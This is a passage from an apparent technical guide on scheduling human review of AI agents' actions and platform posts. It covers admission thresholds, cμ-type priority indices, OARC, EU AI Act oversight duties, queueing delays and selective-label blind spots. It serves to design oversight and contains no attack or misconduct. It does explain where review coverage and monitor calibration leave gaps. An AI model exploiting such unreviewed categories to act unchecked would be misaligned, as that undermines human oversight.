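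Platforms usually set two thresholds on a model's estimate of how harmful a post is likely to be. They remove posts above the upper threshold, keep those below the lower one, and send the rest to human reviewers. This is reasonable if the estimates are equally uncertain for every kind of post, because the model is then most likely to be wrong about borderline posts.

But types of posts are rarely equally uncertain. Suppose we score the harm each post does per hour it stays up, with negative scores for beneficial posts. Every post of one type scores −0.1. In another type, nine posts in ten score −5 and the tenth scores 15, for an average of −3. The two-threshold rule sends the first type to reviewers because its average is closer to zero, but they never change the decision. The rule may leave the second type up without review, although a tenth of those posts do serious damage.

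Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to how busy the reviewers are. On a heavy day, more posts fall between the thresholds than reviewers can read, and on a quiet day, reviewers run out of work while the software makes mistakes on posts just outside that range.

Lykouris and Weng replace the thresholds with a comparison between the loss that a review would avoid and the congestion that the item would add. Their basic algorithm assumes that the platform already knows how costs vary within each type:

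1. Work out the expected loss per period from keeping an unreviewed post of that type, and from removing it. In the second type above, keeping costs 0.1 × 15, or 1.5, and removing costs 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. The software takes the cheaper option, which is to keep the post, with a loss r of 1.5.
2. Multiply r by the post's lifetime ℓ, the number of periods in which people will see it. This is the loss that a review could avoid.
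3. Count the posts of the same type already waiting, Q. This stands for the delay that one more would impose on later posts.
4. Admit the post if β × r × ℓ is greater than Q, where β is a weight that sets how much congestion a given loss justifies.

When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm picks from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how hard that type is to review. (Ranking by harm prevented per minute is the subject of the next section.)

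In the running example, letting an action run is the cheaper choice without review, and the harm figures already cover its whole lifetime. The loss that a review avoids is then the chance of a bad item times its harm. With β set at 100, the rule gives these limits:

| Category | Loss a review avoids | Admit a new item when |
|---|---:|---|
| A. Production changes | 0.5 | fewer than 50 are waiting |
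| B. Payments | 0.2 | fewer than 20 are waiting |
| C. Customer messages | 0.02 | fewer than 2 are waiting |
| D. Code changes | 0.2 | fewer than 20 are waiting |
| E. Internal edits and queries | 0.001 | none is waiting |

If two reviewers are off sick, the queues reach these limits sooner and the software automatically admits fewer items. No queue can grow without end. However, the rule minimises total loss and does not guarantee reviews for any one category. If reviewers always have more valuable work, a single internal edit can wait indefinitely in its category's only place, so the company still needs floors.

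### Admitting items in order to learn

A company seldom knows in advance what share of the items in each category are bad, and it learns this mainly from what people review. If the software stops admitting a category to the queue because the first few items were fine, the company may never collect the evidence needed to correct that decision.

One common remedy, called optimism, is to use the highest loss that the evidence so far makes plausible. The software then admits more items from categories it knows little about, which improves its estimates. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because an optimistic estimate includes only what a review would save on the current item. It omits the benefit to every later item of the same type, which the software might otherwise keep or remove wrongly. Setting aside some reviewers just to label examples can waste their time when arrivals change.

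Their learning algorithm therefore adds a separate queue that reviewers handle first. A post must enter it when the estimates for its type are so uncertain that a wrong rule could be harmful. The queue holds only one post at a time, so learning can't take up the reviewers' whole day. At the example company, the first travel bookings made by a new tool could enter review this way.

The forced place can't replace a floor, though, because a type stops qualifying for it once the software is confident about that type. The mathematical model lets arrivals and staffing change over time but keeps the distribution of costs within each type fixed. A company that switches its agents to a new AI model can't assume that distribution will stay the same, and should discard at least some of the software's confidence when it switches.

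Even counting each type's queue separately becomes wasteful when there are thousands of types. The third version of the algorithm groups types with similar review times, measures congestion by group, and sends posts within a group to review in order of arrival. It estimates harm from features that types share, so reviewing one type also improves its estimates for others. These groups can be used alongside the nested categories but can't replace them, because two kinds of output may take equally long to review and do very different harm.

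### What the regret bounds guarantee

Lykouris and Weng measure *average regret*, the loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark that knows how costs vary within each type and has the same limited reviewers. Relying only on AI, or sending everything to people, can produce regret that grows at least in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. With their basic algorithm, regret grows at most with the square root of the product of the number of types and that lifetime, so the bound rises tenfold if posts last 100 times longer. They also prove that no deterministic rule can improve on this square-root growth with lifetime.

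Having to learn the costs adds another term to the bound, which shrinks with the square root of the time the system has been running. Pooling types into groups replaces the number of types in the bound with the number of groups, but adds a penalty for differences in review time within a group. This penalty doesn't shrink as the system gains experience. Using fewer groups reduces one part of the bound but may increase the other, so designers still have to choose how finely to group outputs.

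These bounds describe how losses grow but omit the constants a company would need to predict its own losses. They also assume that reviewers always recognise a harmful post, which the experiments on permission prompts give little reason to expect. Harm from a post builds up while it stays online, so even a late review prevents some of it, but a bad payment does most of its damage at once. For actions like payments, ℓ should cover only the time in which a reviewer can still stop or reverse them.

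### Outputs that the law reserves for people

Legal duties can override a rule for what enters the review queue. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

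These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses affected. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in these areas, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

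Article 14 generally requires that people be able to oversee a system, not that they read every output. A company could comply by reviewing a sample of outputs and having a working stop button, if these made oversight effective for the risk involved. The clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

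None of the example company's five categories is high-risk merely because an agent does the work. But if its agents began to screen job applicants, those outputs would need their own category, with named overseers, rather than being grouped with internal edits. If the company ran a face-matching system that produced 50 matches a day, and two people had to spend four minutes each checking every match, these legally required checks would take 400 of its 1,500 daily review minutes before it could set any floor.

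## Ranking outputs by the harm a minute of review prevents

After any checks that the law requires, the company still has to decide what its reviewers read in the time that remains. Because reviewing time is scarce, a sensible schedule gets as much as it can out of each minute. An item's *priority index* is the harm that a minute spent reviewing it can be expected to prevent:

priority index = chance of being bad × harm if bad × catch rate / minutes of review

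The first two factors give the expected harm of leaving the item unread, as in the admission rule, and the catch rate reduces that to the part a review would prevent. With the catch rate still at 1, the running example gives these figures:

| Category | Expected harm per item | Minutes each | Priority index | Minutes to review all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Production changes | 0.5 | 6 | 0.083 | 600 |
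| B. Payments | 0.2 | 3 | 0.067 | 2,400 |
| D. Code changes | 0.2 | 10 | 0.020 | 10,000 |
| C. Customer messages | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 6,000 |
| E. Internal edits and queries | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 14,100 |

Reviewers who follow this order read all 100 production changes in 600 minutes, then 300 of the 800 payments in the remaining 900. They prevent 50 units of harm from the production changes and 60 from the payments. The total of 110 is 22% of the 504 units that the day's actions would otherwise cause, and preventing it takes 4.5% of the reading. If they read 4.5% of every category instead, they would prevent about 23 units.

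No other use of the 1,500 minutes prevents more harm. A minute moved from reviewing payments to reviewing code changes prevents 0.020 units of harm instead of 0.067, and any other move down the list also reduces the harm prevented.

Simpler rankings can look reasonable but prevent much less harm. If the company wanted to find as many bad items as possible, its reviewers would read 1,000 customer messages a day and find ten bad ones, compared with an average of 3.5 under the index, but this would prevent only 20 units of harm. Ranking by the chance of being bad puts code changes first, and reviewing the 150 that fit into a day prevents 30 units. Ranking by expected harm per item ranks payments and code changes equally, although a code change takes more than three times as long to read.

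The catch rate can also change the order. If reviewers recognise 80% of bad payments but only half of bad production changes, the index becomes 0.053 for payments and 0.042 for production changes, and payments move to the top. Payments rank first whenever the catch rate for production changes is below four-fifths of the rate for payments.

A monitor that gives each item its own risk score lets the company rank individual items. In the earlier example, six of the 20 refunds to new bank accounts are bad, so each refund has an index of 0.3 × 20 / 3, or 2.0, far above anything in the table. The other 780 payments contain only two bad ones, so their index drops to 0.017, just below that of code changes. Reviewers would spend an hour on the refunds, then read the production changes, then 84 code changes, and prevent about 187 units of harm instead of 110.

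### The cμ rule and its proof

The index is based on the *cμ rule* from scheduling theory. Under this rule, the waiting item with the highest c × μ is served first, where c is the cost of keeping the item waiting for one unit of time and μ is the service rate (1 divided by the review time). According to *The cμ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment* (Atar, Giat and Shimkin, 2010), Smith first suggested the rule in 1956, and Cox and Smith showed in 1961 that it is optimal for a queue with random arrivals.

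For a fixed batch of items, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a reviewer will read two items back to back, starting t minutes from now. They cost c₁ and c₂ per minute until their reviews end, and the reviews take m₁ and m₂ minutes. The two possible orders cost

item 1 first: c₁(t + m₁) + c₂(t + m₁ + m₂)

item 2 first: c₂(t + m₂) + c₁(t + m₁ + m₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves c₂m₁ − c₁m₂. Reading item 1 first therefore gives a lower total when c₁m₂ is greater than c₂m₁, that is, when c₁/m₁ is greater than c₂/m₂. Swapping the two items affects no others, because the pair finishes at the same time in either order. Any schedule not sorted by c/m, highest first, contains at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the total. Repeated swaps lead to the sorted schedule, so no schedule has a lower total.

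For example, a payment takes 3 minutes to review, a code change takes 10, and each causes 0.2 units of harm per minute until its review is finished. If the reviewer reads the payment first, the total harm is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 3.2 units. If the reviewer reads the code change first, the total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 = 4.6 units.

The proof assumes that the scheduler knows c and that c stays the same while the item waits. It also assumes one reviewer, known review times, and a batch that is complete at the start, but these assumptions matter less. Cox and Smith allowed for random arrivals. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a research report from Georgia Tech, found the same ratio nearly optimal for a batch shared among several machines, even with uncertain processing times.

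Scheduling can become hard when jobs become available at set times or when some must precede others. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), a textbook, covers these versions. Many are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Review teams face an ordering constraint when a reviewer has to read one code change to understand another that builds on it. They can usually treat such a chain as one longer item.

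### Costs that rise with delay

Waiting often becomes more expensive as it goes on. A customer may not mind if a refund request sits for an hour, but may cancel the account after two days. Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, extended the cμ rule to costs that are convex, meaning that each further hour costs at least as much as the one before. His *generalised cμ rule* works as follows:

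1. Within each category, look only at the item that has waited longest.
2. Find its marginal cost, which is what one more unit of waiting would add at its present age.
3. Multiply by the service rate, and review the item with the highest result.

Suppose delaying a payment causes a constant 0.2 units of harm an hour, so the payment's index stays at 0.067. Delaying a code change for τ hours causes 0.05τ² units of harm, and one more hour adds about 0.1τ. If the code change takes ten minutes to review, its index is 0.01τ, so it moves ahead of the payment after 6 hours and 40 minutes without anyone marking it as urgent.

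Van Mieghem's result holds approximately for a system running near full capacity. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) found steps missing from his proof and supplied conditions under which the result holds. One condition is that marginal cost must rise at or above some minimum rate. *Dynamic scheduling with convex delay costs revisited* reports that the rule can be improved at ordinary loads. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) replaces it with one based on Whittle's index, a priority number for items whose state changes as they wait.

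At the running example's load of 22, the rule helps little when applied to the full stream of outputs, because every backlog would keep ageing and reviewers would always be reading the oldest items. The rule suits a queue that an admission rule has already cut to roughly what reviewers can finish.

### Items that expire

In an overloaded queue, many items leave without a review. A customer stops reading a misleading message, or a faulty draft goes out of date. Atar and colleagues let each category's unreviewed items drop out at a rate θ, so that an item lasts 1/θ on average. They proved that in a large overloaded system, the lowest long-run cost comes from ranking by

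c × μ / θ

The reason lies in how the queue balances. In a steady state, items arrive at a rate λ and leave either through review or by expiring. If z reviewers work on a category and q items wait, then

λ = μz + θq, so q = (λ − μz) / θ

Each extra reviewer shortens that category's queue by μ/θ items. Since each waiting item costs c per unit of time, the saving is cμ/θ.

Suppose an incorrect chat message and an incorrect public notice each cause 1 unit of harm an hour and take equally long to review, but the message causes harm for an hour and the notice for a day. The cμ rule ranks them equally. The cμ/θ rule gives the notice 24 times the priority because reviewing it prevents 24 hours of harm instead of one.

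If an item causes a one-off loss when it expires without review, c in the formula becomes c plus θ times that loss. If waiting itself does no harm, θ cancels and the index is the loss times μ, so the ranking doesn't need an estimate of how long items last. The running example uses this index, since an unreviewed item there does its expected harm once and takes a known number of minutes to read.

The proof assumes that there are many reviewers and that an item's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. A team of five doesn't satisfy the first assumption well. The rule can also fail when the arrival rate is close to capacity. For that case, *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2023) derives a condition under which reversing the rule's order of two categories gives a better result. This is a minor worry in the running example, which is heavily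 overloaded.

### Reviews of unpredictable length

So far each review has had a fixed length, but a reviewer can often tell within a minute or two whether an item will be quick. The *Gittins index* takes account of this. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain that for a job of unknown length, the index is based on the lowest ratio of expected time spent to the chance of finishing, across all possible stopping points. Suppose half of all code changes take 2 minutes to review and half take 18, with equal expected harm. The average is still 10 minutes and the ordinary index 0.020. But two minutes of reading has a 50% chance of completing the review, which gives 4 minutes per completed review and an index of 0.2 / 4, or 0.05. If the review isn't finished by then, 16 minutes remain and the index falls to 0.0125, just below that of a customer message, so the reviewer should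 put the change aside. This policy minimises average waiting time, weighted by expected harm, for one reviewer whose items arrive at random, provided that the reviewer can stop and resume without losing time. Scully and Terenin warn that the index becomes hard to compute when an item can be in very many states, so most teams will do better with a simple rule such as "give every code change two minutes first".

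### When the action has already run

If an agent has already acted, the index should count only the harm a reviewer could still prevent when reading the output. That harm usually shrinks as the output ages.

If the company can recover all of a payment within an hour but only a tenth of it afterwards, the payment's index is 0.067 during that hour and then drops to 0.0067, below the index of a customer message. Reviewing 300 payments prevents 60 units of harm if they are fresh, but only 6 if they are from yesterday. A bad production change might instead do its 100 units of harm evenly over ten hours. After six hours, 40 units remain and its index has fallen from 0.083 to 0.033, so reviewers should check a fresh payment first.

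Here the newest items deserve priority, whereas under Van Mieghem's rule an item gains priority as it ages. Both orderings rank items by the harm a review can still prevent. A late refund does more harm with every further hour, while most of the damage from an old payment has already happened.

An old item may still be worth reviewing because it can expose a fault that would affect later ones. If a bad payment came from a fault that would produce four more before anyone noticed, catching it prevents the harm from those four, even if nobody can recover the first. The company can add that prevented harm to the item's harm figure, although the amount will usually be a guess.

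When requests need approval in advance, the harm from waiting is idle time, which affects harmless requests as much as bad ones. If reviewers will get through every request, they should rank each one by the harm its delay causes, divided by the minutes it takes to review. Risk should determine the order only when some requests will go ahead unreviewed.

### Harm that nobody can predict yet

Some harm depends on events after the item enters the queue. A post that breaks a platform's rules does more damage the more people see it, and its audience is hard to forecast. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, examine three rankings that content platforms have used or considered:

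- **pViolating** ranks posts by the estimated probability that they break the rules. LinkedIn has used it.
- **Velocity** multiplies that probability by the number of views in the last period. Meta has used it, and it resembles the cμ rule because it looks at the cost of waiting now.
- **pIV** multiplies the probability by the predicted number of views still to come. It comes from work on a simulator of Meta's review system, and resembles the cμ/θ rule.

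An example shows how both cμ and cμ/θ can fail. In every period, one text post and one video arrive, and a reviewer can handle only one of them. An unreviewed text post causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video causes 3 units in its first period. After that, half of the videos ("blue") cause no more harm, while the other half ("red") go viral and cause 6 units in each of the next four periods. Nobody can tell red from blue at first.

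A new video does more harm than a new text, in this period (3 units against 2) and over its life (an average of 15 against 10). Both principles therefore send every new video to the reviewer, who never reads a text. The unread texts do 10 units of harm per period, while half the reviews go to blue videos that were about to become harmless anyway.

Letting each video run for one period results in less harm. If last period's video turns out to be red, the reviewer takes it, and otherwise takes the new text. Every video then causes 3 units of harm, and half of the texts go unread, causing 10 units each, so the average harm is 3 + 5, or 8 units.

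### Charging a price for each review

Gocmen and colleagues build this kind of waiting into an index called Opportunity-adjusted Remaining Cost, or OARC. They compare the decision to a skier's choice between renting equipment each day and buying it once. Leaving a post in the queue is like renting, since it costs something each period. Reviewing it is like buying, at a price γ that stands for the other posts the reviewer could have read. The calculation has three steps:

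1. Set γ by solving a simplified version of the queue that uses average flows. It approximates the cost that one more review would save.
2. Work backwards from the end of a post's life. At each stage, the lowest achievable cost is either γ, for a review now, or this period's cost plus the lowest expected cost afterwards, whichever is smaller.
3. Rank posts by this period's cost plus that lowest expected future cost.

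The third step differs from pIV because it caps the future. However viral a post may become, the platform could still pay γ to stop it later, so the possibility adds no more than γ to today's index. In the example, the right price is 10, which gives these indices:

| Waiting post | Cost this period | Expected cost if never reviewed | OARC index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red video, one period old | 6 | 24 | 16 |
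| New text | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| New video | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Blue video, one period old | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A new video scores 8, which is 3 plus half of 10, because it has an even chance of needing a review next period. It now ranks below a new text, and a video known to be red ranks above both. This ranking gives the better policy described above.

The company in the running example spends its last minute of review each day on payments, which prevents 0.067 units of harm, so another reviewer with 300 minutes a day would prevent 20 more units a day. The company can compare that benefit with the reviewer's salary if it can put a monetary value on a unit of harm.

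Gocmen and colleagues proved that OARC comes close to the best possible policy in large overloaded systems. The gap grows at most about as fast as the square root of the system's size, while the total cost grows in proportion to size, so the gap shrinks towards zero as a share of the total. But the bound includes a factor of 1,930 and is even larger if posts rarely expire, so it is too loose to be informative for a small team.

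Computing the exact index is also difficult with real data, so the authors propose a simpler version, HOARC:

index = probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped at γ)

Setting γ to zero turns this into Velocity, and a very large γ makes it behave much like pIV. A platform that already predicts views can retrain its model on the capped figure. The cap also makes prediction easier, because a few extremely popular posts no longer dominate the errors. On test data, the typical error was about 416,000 views with the cap and 1.87 million without it.

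### The simulated gains

The main simulation used daily view counts for 14,041 YouTube videos. Gocmen and colleagues trained the prediction model on half of them and drew arrivals from the other half, about 100 per period for 500 periods. They gave each video a random probability of breaking the rules and used it to randomly decide whether the video did. Reviewers could review between 1% and 20% of the arriving videos.

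Across that range, HOARC left at least 3.6% fewer views of violating videos than Velocity or pIV. Ranking by probability alone did worse than all three. HOARC matched the results of Velocity or pIV with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. For an overloaded team, the saving in hours is the more impressive result because it adds capacity without hiring.

HOARC improves on Velocity, the simpler rule, more when harm is unpredictable, and only slightly when current harm is a good guide to future harm. In a simulation of ordinary user posts, HOARC reduced violating views by 0.6% to 6%, with savings of 10% to 20% in reviewer hours. For online ads, whose views are steadier because platforms control how they spend an advertiser's budget, it saved only a few per cent of reviewer hours relative to Velocity. It had no consistent advantage when reviewers could read less than about 2% of the ads.

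Two of the four authors work at Meta, which also funded the research through an agreement with MIT. The main test used real view counts but synthetic violations, and its simulated reviewers never made mistakes. A version of HOARC given the true future view counts did far better than the practical version, so prediction quality limits the result more than the ranking formula does.

Some agent actions can wait for review. A new internal script might run once or spread to every team, and reviewers will be able to tell which from a day of usage. Delaying the review does little harm and may make it unnecessary. Waiting doesn't help in the same way with a payment, because learning more about it an hour later won't bring the money back.

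### How wrong estimates change the order

Errors in the estimates can change the ranking only if they affect some categories more than others. If the company overstates every harm by a factor of two, all the indices double and the order stays the same. An error of 25% in one category relative to the other is enough to swap production changes and payments, while internal edits would need an index more than 13 times higher to rank above even customer messages.

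The table shows what happens if one estimate in the running example is wrong by a factor of ten. The last column gives the harm the misranked schedule prevents, calculated from the true values.

| Error in one estimate | False index | Resulting order | Harm prevented a day |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| None | – | A, B, D, C, E | 110 |
| Harm of internal edits ten times too high | 0.010 | A, B, D, C, E | 110 |
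| Risk of production changes ten times too low | 0.008 | B, D, C, A, E | 100 |
| Harm of payments ten times too low | 0.007 | A, D, C, B, E | 68 |
| Harm of code changes ten times too high | 0.200 | D, A, B, C, E | 30 |
| Harm of customer messages ten times too high | 0.133 | C, A, B, D, E | 20 |

Overestimating the harm a minute of review prevents is most damaging when the category is large. Customer messages would take 6,000 minutes to review in full, so if an overestimate ranks them first, reviewers spend the whole day on them and read no payments or production changes. Overestimating production changes would have no effect, since they already rank first and need only 600 minutes. Underestimating them has little effect, because reviewers spend the time on payments, which are almost as valuable to review.

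The opposite mistake with messages would let through just as much harm. If a bad message did 20 units of harm and the company believed it did 2, its reviewers would prevent 110 units when they could have prevented 200. Rounding uncertain harms up is therefore no safer than rounding them down when the extra review time has to be taken from other outputs.

Gocmen and colleagues proved that if every OARC index is within ε of its true value, the bound on extra cost worsens only in proportion to ε. They also tested probabilities that were not *calibrated*. A risk score is calibrated if, among items scored at 10%, one in ten is bad. With random errors of up to 27 percentage points in either direction, every ranking did worse, but HOARC generally kept its lead on videos and user posts. On ads, it fell behind the best alternative when errors were large.

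This robustness may not carry over to agent actions. In the YouTube simulation, half of all videos broke the rules on average, so an error of three percentage points was relatively small. In the running example, only 0.5% of production changes are bad, so the same error could make a change look seven times as risky as it is. The simulated errors were also independent across videos, but a monitor that is inaccurate about payments will probably err in the same direction on most of them, which would move the whole category up or down the ranking.

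The company can check calibration from its own records by grouping reviewed items by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that turned out to be bad. To do this, it must review some low-scoring items and allow for the bad items its reviewers miss.

Harm is harder to check than risk. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) studies a scheduler that starts without knowing the cost of waiting. It measures the scheduler's extra cost against the cμ rule with known costs, and seeks a policy whose extra cost grows more slowly than the total cost. But a company may see too few bad production changes to learn what one typically costs, and the effects of a misleading customer message may never reach its records.

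It can at least find out which guesses matter. The break-even harm, above which a category should take time from payments, is

break-even harm = 0.067 × minutes of review / (chance of being bad × catch rate)

This is 10 units for customer messages, five times the current estimate of 2. It is about 33 units for code changes, just over three times the estimate, and about 67 times the estimate for internal edits. The company doesn't need to know whether a bad internal edit does 1 unit of harm or 5. It should focus on estimating the harm from bad code changes, where a plausible error in the estimate would change which outputs people read.

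### Catastrophes too rare to estimate

An expected value can depend almost entirely on one outcome nobody has observed. Suppose one internal edit in a million destroys customer records and does 100,000 units of harm, a thousand times as much as a bad production change. This adds 0.1 to the expected harm of every internal edit. The index for internal edits rises from 0.001 to 0.101, which moves them from last place to first. If the true rate is one in 100 million, their index is only 0.002 and they stay last.

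The company can't practically tell these rates apart by counting disasters. With 14,100 edits a day, it would expect one such disaster every 71 days at the higher rate and one every 19 years at the lower. Three months without a disaster would be unsurprising at either rate, so the order of the entire queue would depend on someone's guess.

Putting all edits first would also be a poor defence. Reviewers could read 1,500 a day, about a tenth of all edits, so they would miss nine in ten disastrous ones. They would see a disastrous edit once every 667 days on average, after hundreds of thousands of harmless ones, and the evidence on rare targets suggests they might not recognise it.

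The company does better to identify the edits that could destroy customer records. Perhaps only ten a day come from agents with permission to delete those records. If all the catastrophic risk lies in those ten edits, each has an index of about 141 at the higher rate and 1.4 at the lower. Both are far above a production change's 0.083, so a hundredfold disagreement about the risk no longer affects the decision. Reviewing the ten edits takes ten minutes a day, and because there are so few, the company can require approval before they run.

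## Finding which categories the ranking leaves unreviewed

Ranking by harm prevented per minute makes the best use of a day's reviewing if the estimates are right. But at the example company, reviewing production changes and payments takes the whole day, so nobody reads customer messages, code changes or internal edits. These three categories contain 95.5% of all actions, about 90% of the bad ones and 58% of the expected harm. The ranking will be the same tomorrow, so they will go unread again.

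A company can find its unread categories before the schedule starts by adding up the minutes in rank order:

| Category, in rank order | Minutes to review all | Minutes needed by higher categories | Minutes it gets | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Production changes | 600 | 0 | 600 | 100% |
| B. Payments | 2,400 | 600 | 900 | 37.5% |
| D. Code changes | 10,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |
| C. Customer messages | 6,000 | 13,000 | 0 | 0% |
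| E. Internal edits and queries | 14,100 | 19,000 | 0 | 0% |

Each category gets only what the categories above it leave. If they need the whole capacity or more, it gets nothing.

Hiring more reviewers extends coverage to the lower categories slowly. With ten reviewers instead of five, the company would review every payment but still no code changes. It would need 44 reviewers to reach the customer messages and 64 to reach the internal edits.

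A category can also lose its reviews because another one grows. If the agents made 250 production changes a day instead of 100, reviewing them would take all 1,500 minutes. Coverage of payments would drop from 37.5% to zero, even though payments hadn't changed. The company should redo this calculation when volumes shift, for a busy day as well as an average one.

Scoring items individually changes which outputs go unread but doesn't shorten the list much. When the company scored refunds to new accounts separately, its reviewers reached 84 code changes but none of the 780 other payments.

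### Long waits before the queue is overloaded

An admission rule can cut the queue to what reviewers are able to finish. Every admitted item then gets a review eventually, but items in a low category may wait so long that the review is useless. Cobham's formula, from *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), gives the average wait when reviewers always take the highest-ranked item available:

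W_k = W_0 / ((1 − σ_{k−1})(1 − σ_k))

W_k is the average time an item in the category ranked k waits before the reviewer opens it. σ_k is the combined load of that category and all those ranked above it, and σ_{k−1} is the load of those above it alone. W_0 is the average time a new arrival waits for the reviewer to finish the current item. The formula assumes random arrivals, one reviewer who never interrupts a review, and a σ_k below 1.

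Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives it from Little's law. An item in the top category waits for the item in hand, and then for others of its own category that came earlier. There are λ₁W₁ of these on average, and reading them takes ρ₁W₁, where ρ₁ is the category's load. So W₁ = W_0 + ρ₁W₁, which gives W₁ = W_0 / (1 − ρ₁). For the second category there are more terms:

W₂ = W_0 + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂

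The two middle terms account for the items of both categories already waiting. The last term accounts for the top-category items that arrive during the wait and are reviewed first. Solving for W₂ gives Cobham's formula, and the same reasoning works for each lower rank.

Suppose a small category with a load of 0.05 ranks below a busy one with a load of 0.70. The small category's average wait is W_0 / (0.30 × 0.25), or about 13 times W_0. If the busy category's load rises to 0.90, the small category's wait becomes W_0 / (0.10 × 0.05), or 200 times W_0.

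In minutes, the change is slightly larger, because W_0 rises too. If every review takes exactly four minutes, the small category's wait rises from 20 minutes to more than six hours, and the busy category's from 5 minutes to 19. The total load is 0.95, so the queue is stable, and a manager who watched the load or the busy category would see little wrong. But if the company can recover a payment only within an hour, a review after six hours is almost useless.

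### Why reordering doesn't remove the waiting

Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved a limit on what reordering can achieve. For random arrivals, the sum of each category's average wait multiplied by its load is the same under every order in a large class that includes strict priority and first come, first served.

When the busy category has a load of 0.90 and the small one a load of 0.05, strict priority for the busy category gives waits of 10W_0 and 200W_0. If the reviewer took items in order of arrival, both categories would wait 20W_0. Strict priority therefore halves the busy category's wait and makes the small category's ten times as long. The load-weighted sum of the waits is 19W_0 in both cases, since 0.90 × 10W_0 + 0.05 × 200W_0 = 0.95 × 20W_0.

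Dijkstra's *On Kleinrock's Theorem* (1982) proves in a few lines that review order doesn't change the total wait when each item's wait is weighted by its own review time. Suppose a reviewer is about to read a 3-minute payment and then a 10-minute code change. Reversing them makes the payment wait 10 minutes longer and the code change 3 minutes less. The payment's weighted wait rises by 3 × 10 and the code change's falls by 10 × 3, so the total stays the same. A series of such swaps can turn any order into any other.

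Ranking is still useful under the law. A minute of waiting does more harm for some items than for others, so shifting the waiting to items where it does little harm reduces the total, as the cμ rule does. But rearranging the queue can shorten the wait for the lowest category only by making something else wait longer. To avoid that, a company must admit fewer items or find more review time.

Dijkstra's version also requires that no reviewer sits idle while items wait, and that the order doesn't affect how long reviews take. Reviewers who hurry when the queue grows, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, break the second condition. With several reviewers, such as the example company's team of five, the law is only an approximate guide to what reordering can do. For example, if two reviewers receive three items at once that take 1, 1 and 2 minutes, the weighted total is 1 when a short item waits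 and 2 when the long one does.

### What nobody learns about an unread category

If nobody reviews a category, it gets no *labels* (reviewers' verdicts of good or bad), so a wrong estimate of its risk can go uncorrected indefinitely.

Suppose 20% of code changes are bad, not 2% as the company estimates. They do 2,000 units of harm a day instead of 200. Their true priority index is 0.2 × 10 / 10, or 0.20, more than twice that of production changes, and reviewers who spent the whole day on them would prevent 300 units of harm instead of the current 110. The company still ranks code changes third, so nobody reviews them and the review records contain no evidence against the 2% estimate. The company believes it prevents 22% of the day's harm when it prevents less than 5%.

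The opposite mistake, overestimating risk, corrects itself. If the company believed that 20% of code changes were bad when only 2% were, code changes would rank first for review. Reviewers would read 150 on the first day and find about three bad ones instead of the expected 30, giving the company good reason to lower its estimate. Review therefore tends to correct overestimates, but underestimates persist in the categories that nobody reviews.

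Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. When a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime if released, which is what courts want risk-assessment tools to predict. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses the example of lenders, who see whether someone repays only if they make the loan. It relates the problem to bandit learning, where a learner sees only the result of the option it picks. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing and content moderation among the other fields with this problem, and both are close to the review of agents' work.

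Statistical corrections can help when reviewers read some items of every kind. If they read one in ten, chosen at random, each can be counted as ten. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to recover exact answers from incomplete labels. The first is that, among items whose records look alike, the chance of having a label doesn't depend on whether the item is bad. The second, *strict overlap*, is that this chance never gets too close to zero for any kind of item. A strict ranking violates strict overlap because three of the five categories have no chance of review, so weighting can't produce estimates for them.

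Even with some labels, a company shouldn't rely too heavily on such corrections. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. Guaranteeing poorly understood types a place in review, as Lykouris and Weng do, doesn't solve the problem either, because the software may be wrong even when its confidence is high.

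### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

A schedule that updates itself based on what reviewers find can make an early error worse. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this for software that uses past crime records to decide where police patrol.

This model of predictive policing has one officer, two areas, and an urn that contains red balls for one area and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour. The added balls count crimes that the police have found, but the software treats them as a measure of where crime happens.

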